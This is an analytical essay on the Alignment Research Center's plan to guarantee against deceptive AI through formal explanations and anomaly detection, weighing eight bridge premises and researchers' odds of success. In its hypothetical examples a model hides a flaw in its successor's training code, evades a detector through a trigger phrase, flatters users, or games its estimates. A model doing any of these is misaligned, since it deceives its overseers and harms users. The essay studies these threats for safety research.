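The Rabin–Miller test, a better one, can tell the difference because it also checks intermediate results. For 561 and $a = 2$, $2^{280}$ leaves remainder 1 and $2^{140}$ leaves remainder 67, so the square of 67 leaves remainder 1. This shows that 561 is not prime, because when dividing by a prime, a square leaves remainder 1 only if the number squared leaves remainder 1 or −1. But mathematicians had Fermat's test long before they found reliable fast tests in the 1970s, and there is no obvious way to turn Fermat's test into one of these automatically. A trained model might similarly contain a good test for whether people will appear to be safe, but nothing that separates real safety from tampering.

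For every pair of clearly distinct mechanisms Christiano knew of, some known efficient algorithm could tell them apart. But he put the chance at only about 20% that some formal version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering. A proof of the no-coincidence conjecture would not change that estimate much. Primes and Carmichael numbers both have short, checkable reasons for passing Fermat's test, and the difficulty is telling which reason applies to a given number.

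If a model could not tell safety from tampering, it would choose plans that lead to tampering without representing them as tampering. It would have no bad motive, so even a perfect method for reading motives would miss the danger. If someone asked it whether people were safe, the honest answer would be that it didn't know. ARC allows that one might not want to call this an alignment failure, but argues for preventing it anyway because the AI could still disempower humanity.

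### How far the proposal has got

ARC has also studied an easier problem called safe distillation, in which the meaning of "anomaly" is clear. Developers have a slow model that they trust and train a fast one to give the same answers. An anomaly is any case where the fast model's answer differs from the slow model's. The detector has to notice this about as quickly as the fast model runs, so it can't run the slow one to check. Matolcsi is pessimistic even about this problem. The slow model could be an exhaustive search through all possible chess games, and the fast one a strong neural network. The two often choose the same move, but he can't imagine matching the network's activity to parts of the search.

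Researchers can run experiments before the theory is complete. ARC's 2022 post suggests training a model to behave differently when its input contains a secret trigger, then testing whether a detector recognises such inputs. It also suggests more natural cases, such as a language model writing a story in which a character gets a fact wrong. The model may lack the information, or it may have predicted that the character wouldn't know it. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* describes experiments with many detectors based on such models' internal features. The detectors worked well on some tasks but not all.

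The theory of anomaly detection has not progressed far. In June 2026 Winer listed it as an optional part of ARC's plan. He thinks it would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in ways its developers did not intend. But he writes that nobody has turned this hope into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, "let alone provided serious evidence for it". He can't explain how it would work and has the impression that nobody else at ARC can either. Many of his colleagues remain optimistic, but the work is mostly a low priority for now. Outside ARC, *MAD Agenda* sets out to propose concrete conjectures whose proof or refutation would be progress towards anomaly detection.

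In a reply to Matolcsi, Jacob Hilton says false alarms are among the objections he takes most seriously, but his case for ARC's research does not depend on the detector. He thinks a formal theory of explanations that works convincingly on neural networks would very probably be useful for something, and he treats anomaly detection as a test case that ARC may revise. Christiano says ARC has not spent much time on it recently because he expects the main bottleneck to be finding explanations at all. This is a sensible order of work, but even if ARC fully succeeded at finding explanations, it would still lack a worked-out way to recognise a deceptive one.

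### Harm without a harmful output

A detector that worked perfectly would still judge one output at a time. A commenter on ARC's post about the conjecture suspects that no single output will be catastrophic. On this view, a network will either avoid harm consistently or cause it so consistently that blaming one output makes no sense. The commenter gives the example of young people who treat a chatbot as a mentor and have their questionable ideas validated when they need someone to push back. If each of 100 conversations raises the odds that a user gives to a bad idea by 1%, the odds will nearly triple ($1.01^{100} \approx 2.7$), but no single conversation will stand out.

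If the model also flattered people during training, flattery is part of the normal explanation of its behaviour, and the detector will pass every conversation. Developers could try to judge whole histories of conversations instead, but they would need histories they knew to be harmless, and the damage might take years to appear. The model may simply have learned that people give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, which doesn't require it to be deceptive.

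## The further premises a guarantee against deception needs

Suppose someone proves the conjecture, and a developer wants to conclude that a particular model will almost certainly not deceive people with catastrophic results. The theorem concerns reversible circuits, so the developer also needs bridge premises, which are assumptions that connect the theorem to the model. One reasonable division gives eight of them.

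Each premise below comes with its status (a possible theorem, an empirical claim or a matter of definition) and an example of a world where only that premise is false and the guarantee fails. Some premises begin with "if" or "whenever" so that each can be false while the others are true.

1. *If a trained network has a surprising enough property, it has a short explanation that a fast verifier accepts.* This is a possible theorem, though nobody has a satisfactory statement of it yet. Imagine that the proof for circuits works only because every gate can be undone. The layers of a language model discard information, and some trained models have low loss for no reason that fits into a short string. Their developers have a theorem about circuits and no explanation to check.

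2. *The behaviour that worries developers is improbable enough for the result to apply.* This is an empirical claim, once someone has decided what to compare the model with. Suppose that, of all models with the same low training loss, one in a thousand would lie to its developers in a certain rare situation. That is no outrageous coincidence, so the result covers the low loss but not the lie. The developers get a sound explanation of why the model predicts text well, and it leaves out the lie.

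3. *Whenever an explanation exists, developers can find it at a tolerable cost.* This is an empirical claim, although cryptographers might prove it false for the worst cases. Suppose that explaining a network with a thousand parameters costs as much as training it, and that this ratio grows in proportion to the number of parameters. Explaining a model with a trillion parameters then costs a billion times as much as training it, so nobody does it. The networks in ARC's *AlgZoo*, which ARC offers as hard test cases, have only 8 to 1,408 parameters.

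4. *If the verifier accepts an explanation of a trained model, the explanation is accurate.* In principle this is a possible theorem, because the data, the training program and the random seed determine the model exactly. In practice, developers would have to test it. In the bad world, the search finds an explanation that treats two parts of the model as independent, and the verifier accepts it. The two parts are in fact correlated, and the model's plan to deceive depends on that correlation.

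5. *An accurate explanation gives an accurate estimate for the inputs the model will receive in use.* This is an empirical claim. Suppose the estimate of one disaster in $10^{15}$ prompts is right for last month's prompts. Then someone discovers a phrase that triggers the model's hidden behaviour, and a program sends it a million times in one day.

6. *Some criterion separates deceptive mechanisms from honest ones.* This is a matter of definition. Suppose developers have a complete account of a model and decide to flag any model that can tell when someone is testing it. Honest models can tell too, so the developers relax the criterion until honest models pass, and the deceptive one passes with them.

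7. *Developers can specify catastrophe well enough for a computer to measure it.* This is also a matter of definition. Suppose the detector recognises coups but not sabotage. The model hides a flaw in the code that trains its successor, and a year later the successor seizes power. The estimated chance that the first model would attempt a coup was close to zero, and it was correct.

8. *Training the model to lower the estimate removes the fault and does not hide it.* This is an empirical claim. In the bad world, the estimator is right about every model that ordinary training produces. But when developers train for a low estimate, they get a model on which the estimator is wrong. The estimate falls to one in $10^{15}$, but the model still plans to deceive.

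The accuracy premise can fail because ARC's estimators make assumptions that can be false. Mike Winer gives an example in ARC's overview of its work. To estimate the share of numbers below $2^{30}$ with an even number of prime factors, one can assume that half of them qualify and that different numbers are uncorrelated. Winer claims that when such an assumption fails, there is a further argument that would correct the estimate. But that doesn't help a developer if nobody has found the argument, and the developer can't tell from the estimate alone that one is missing.

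The premise about inputs also has an exception. Winer thinks it is safe to learn about users from samples because nothing has optimised the world to fool us, but makes an exception in a footnote for data poisoning, the deliberate planting of misleading data. This exception may become more important as AI systems read more text written by other AI systems, including copies of themselves.

### Choosing what to measure

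Winer lists "something to align to" among the ingredients of ARC's plan, meaning a mathematically well-defined function, however slow to compute, that scores a model's outputs or the resulting states of the world. Nobody has found a short set of rules that captures morality, so he favours the more modest target of an AI that helps users stay safe and learn about the world according to their present preferences, and leaves hard questions to their future selves.

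Even with this modest target, an AI could score well either by improving the world or by persuading the user that the world has improved. The score must reward only the first, although the user may approve equally of both. Winer considers this problem the most neglected part of ARC's agenda and expects that ARC won't be able to test solutions for years.

As a stand-in for catastrophes, ARC usually uses a group of trusted models that examine each action at length. David Matolcsi points out that this tacitly assumes we can trust many copies of a model debating for a very long time, which doesn't follow from being able to trust one model for a few minutes. He remembers only a vague proposal for checking this assumption.

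A reader of *Returning to ARC* described the general problem using the engineering distinction between verification, which means checking that a product meets its specification, and validation, which means checking that the specification was the right one. A mechanism that responds to whatever the training data labels "diamond" might be tracking diamonds, pictures of diamonds or the habits of the people who wrote the labels. An analysis of the weights could verify that the mechanism works as specified without validating the label. The guarantee against deception can't avoid this difficulty, though Christiano had told the same reader that ARC's current work does, because it deals with computations, whose meaning is exact.

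### Training against the estimate

The same reader asked why a model that games its tests would not learn to game the explanations too. Christiano answers that a model can imitate good behaviour throughout training, so a score based only on behaviour can't distinguish it from an honest model. A score based on the mechanism can, because it also covers what the model would do outside training. He adds that ARC would check its methods against the case of a schemer that wants a low loss as a step towards taking over.

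This is a good answer to a model that deliberately pretends to be safe, but it is less convincing about selection, which requires no intention on the model's part. Suppose training searches among a hundred million variants of a model, of which one in a million is safe, and the estimator passes every safe variant but also wrongly passes one in 10,000 unsafe ones. It then passes 100 safe variants and about 10,000 unsafe ones, so 99% of the variants that pass are unsafe.

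These numbers are invented, and real training doesn't pick variants at random, but the example shows why accuracy on ordinary models is not enough once developers start optimising against the estimate. Winer's plan calls for an "adversarially robust" estimator for this reason. ARC hopes to get one by adding whatever the model learns during training to the explanation, so that the model never contains information the estimator lacks. Nobody has tested this on a model that developers were training to lower its estimate.

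### How many premises there are

The division into eight premises is arbitrary. Christiano describes the same plan as two big bets, and Winer describes it as five ingredients, one of them optional: estimators, tools for recording structure, a way to handle real data, something to align to, and anomaly detection. Someone who gives each item a 90% chance and treats the items as independent gets 81% for two items, 59% for five and 43% for eight, even though the plan is the same. Someone who splits a 90% premise into two independent halves should give each about 95%, but people rarely make this adjustment. Long lists therefore tend to make a plan look less likely to work than it is, though short lists can hide difficulties.

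Some of the eight premises could merge. A theorem about trained networks might apply directly to the behaviour that matters, which would combine premises 1 and 2. The criterion for deception and the definition of catastrophe are partly alternatives, since a developer who can recognise every deceptive mechanism may not need to measure catastrophes, and the reverse may also hold. If either is enough and each has a 90% chance of being available, the chance of having at least one is 99%, and the overall probability rises from 43% to 53%.

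Two more premises may be needed. Another reader of Christiano's post asked whether the plan still works if AI systems go on learning after release. All eight premises assume a fixed set of weights, and an estimate may become wrong as the weights change. The other premise is that an aligned AI will manage to align the systems it builds. Christiano told Matolcsi that ARC's agenda can't promise this, though ARC would try to help automated researchers in the same way as human ones, by giving them good techniques. If both premises are given 90%, the combined probability falls to 35%.

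Making everything formal would still leave premises about the real world. One neural network could generate prompts from random numbers, and another could decide whether each response is catastrophic. "The detector fires on fewer than one prompt in $10^{15}$" would then be a purely mathematical statement that someone could in principle prove. The developer would still have to assume that the generated prompts resemble real ones and that the detector recognises real catastrophes. The generator would also have learned from real data, so the problem of explaining such data would return. Hilton told Matolcsi that he and others had considered this kind of application and did not find it especially compelling.

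### Eight premises at 90%

If the eight premises are independent and each has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is

$$0.9^8 \approx 0.43.$$

So a developer who is fairly confident of every step should still expect that the argument probably fails. To be 90% confident of the conclusion, the developer would need to be about 98.7% confident of each premise. To be 99% confident, they would need about 99.87%.

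Independence is doubtful, though. Without it, if each of the eight premises has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all eight are true could be anywhere from 20% to 90%. It is 90% if the premises are either all true or all false, and 20% if no two of them can be false at once.

There is good reason to expect some of these premises to be true or false together. If training mostly produces tidy structure, explanations are more likely to exist, to take little computation to find and to be accurate. Suppose networks are equally likely to be tidy or messy, and each premise has a 99% chance of being true if they are tidy and an 81% chance if they are messy. Each premise still has a 90% chance overall, but the chance that all eight are true rises to 55%.

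Other premises trade off against each other. A more lenient verifier makes it more likely that every surprising network has an accepted explanation, but less likely that accepted explanations are accurate. A broader definition of catastrophe covers more disasters but makes their probability harder to estimate.

A guarantee against deception matters most for deceptive models, which may be the hardest to explain. Suppose one model in ten is deceptive, and accepted explanations are accurate for all the honest models and none of the deceptive ones. The explanations would then be accurate for 90% of models but useless in every case where developers need them. Tests on ordinary models may therefore leave developers far too confident in the explanations.

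The 43% is the chance that the argument works, and a model can be safe even if the argument fails. Developers would then rely on existing methods for alignment and control. Christiano gives these only a 20–30% chance of breaking down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, though he warns that developers may apply them badly.

### Whether the guarantee needs the theorem

Premise 1 is already about trained networks, so if it is true, the rest of the argument works whether or not the conjecture about reversible circuits is true. The conjecture's only role in the argument is as evidence for premise 1.

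Trained networks could have good explanations even if the conjecture is false. The completeness clause covers every circuit with property P, including those no training process would produce. The conjecture is false if every verifier that meets the soundness clause misses even one circuit at each of infinitely many sizes. At $n = 20$, that would be one circuit out of about $10^{56{,}000}$. We could infer very little about language models from a failure this rare.

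A trained network also has a history, which an arbitrary circuit may lack. Anyone with the data, the training program and the random seed can repeat the training and confirm that it produces the same weights. So a trained network always has a checkable account of its origin, whether or not the conjecture is true. But as with AlphaZero, that account may not reveal how the network behaves in a rare situation. The harder question for trained networks is therefore whether there are explanations that developers can use.

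The Alignment Research Center (ARC) might change its line of research if the conjecture were refuted. A refutation would undermine the no-coincidence principle, which is ARC's main reason to think that networks are explainable, though they could still be explainable even if the conjecture is false.

How far ARC should change its mind would depend on how the conjecture was refuted. If the refutation relied on a few strange circuits that nobody could construct, ARC could reasonably fall back on the claim that whatever gradient descent finds has an explanation. Christiano's first bet, that all computational phenomena have good explanations, goes further than the plan requires. But the fallback would be hard to defend if someone started with random circuits, changed a few gates at a time until property P appeared, and showed that the results usually had no explanation, because that process resembles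 training.

### What odds people give the whole plan

Christiano's estimate of about 10% for ARC's most ambitious goals covers less than the eight premises. In a footnote to *Returning to ARC*, he defines success by three conditions:

- ARC can find explanations of trained models' behaviour automatically and efficiently.
- The methods also work for models trained on real-world data, and separate learning about the environment from testing the model's computations.
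- The explanations give estimates as good as ARC is aiming for, including answers that sampling could never provide.

These conditions correspond roughly to the first five premises. They don't include a criterion for deception, a definition of catastrophe or a demonstration that training against the estimates is safe. If the five premises were independent and equally likely, a 10% chance that all of them hold would mean about a 63% chance for each. If the other three were also independent and each had a 90% chance, the chance that all eight hold would be about 7%. Equal chances for the first five are unrealistic, because Christiano thinks it very likely that explanations exist and that the main difficulty will be finding them.

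His 10% also depends on a deadline, since ARC has to succeed before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. In *Paul Christiano*, a November podcast interview (Patel, 2026), he sees about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow down. So the 90% chance of failure includes the chance that ARC runs out of time, even if every premise is true. In the same interview, he gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

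Christiano doesn't present success as a guarantee either. He thinks it would greatly reduce the risk of a takeover, but says it shouldn't be at all obvious that success would solve the heart of the problem. Counting smaller benefits as well, he estimates that ARC's work over the next few years will lower the risk by a couple of percent, for example from 20% to 19.6%. He considers that exceptional for a small organisation.

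Matolcsi, who left ARC because he had become so sceptical of its ambitious plan, gave the plan about a 0% chance in 2025. He recalled that his former colleagues usually said 10–20%. He admitted that his figure might sound overconfident, but said that with so much at stake, any higher number would have obliged him to keep working at ARC. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how he would bet, and it applies to an older version of the plan. When Christiano described the changes in 2026, Matolcsi thanked him and said he was no longer close enough to the work to engage with them.
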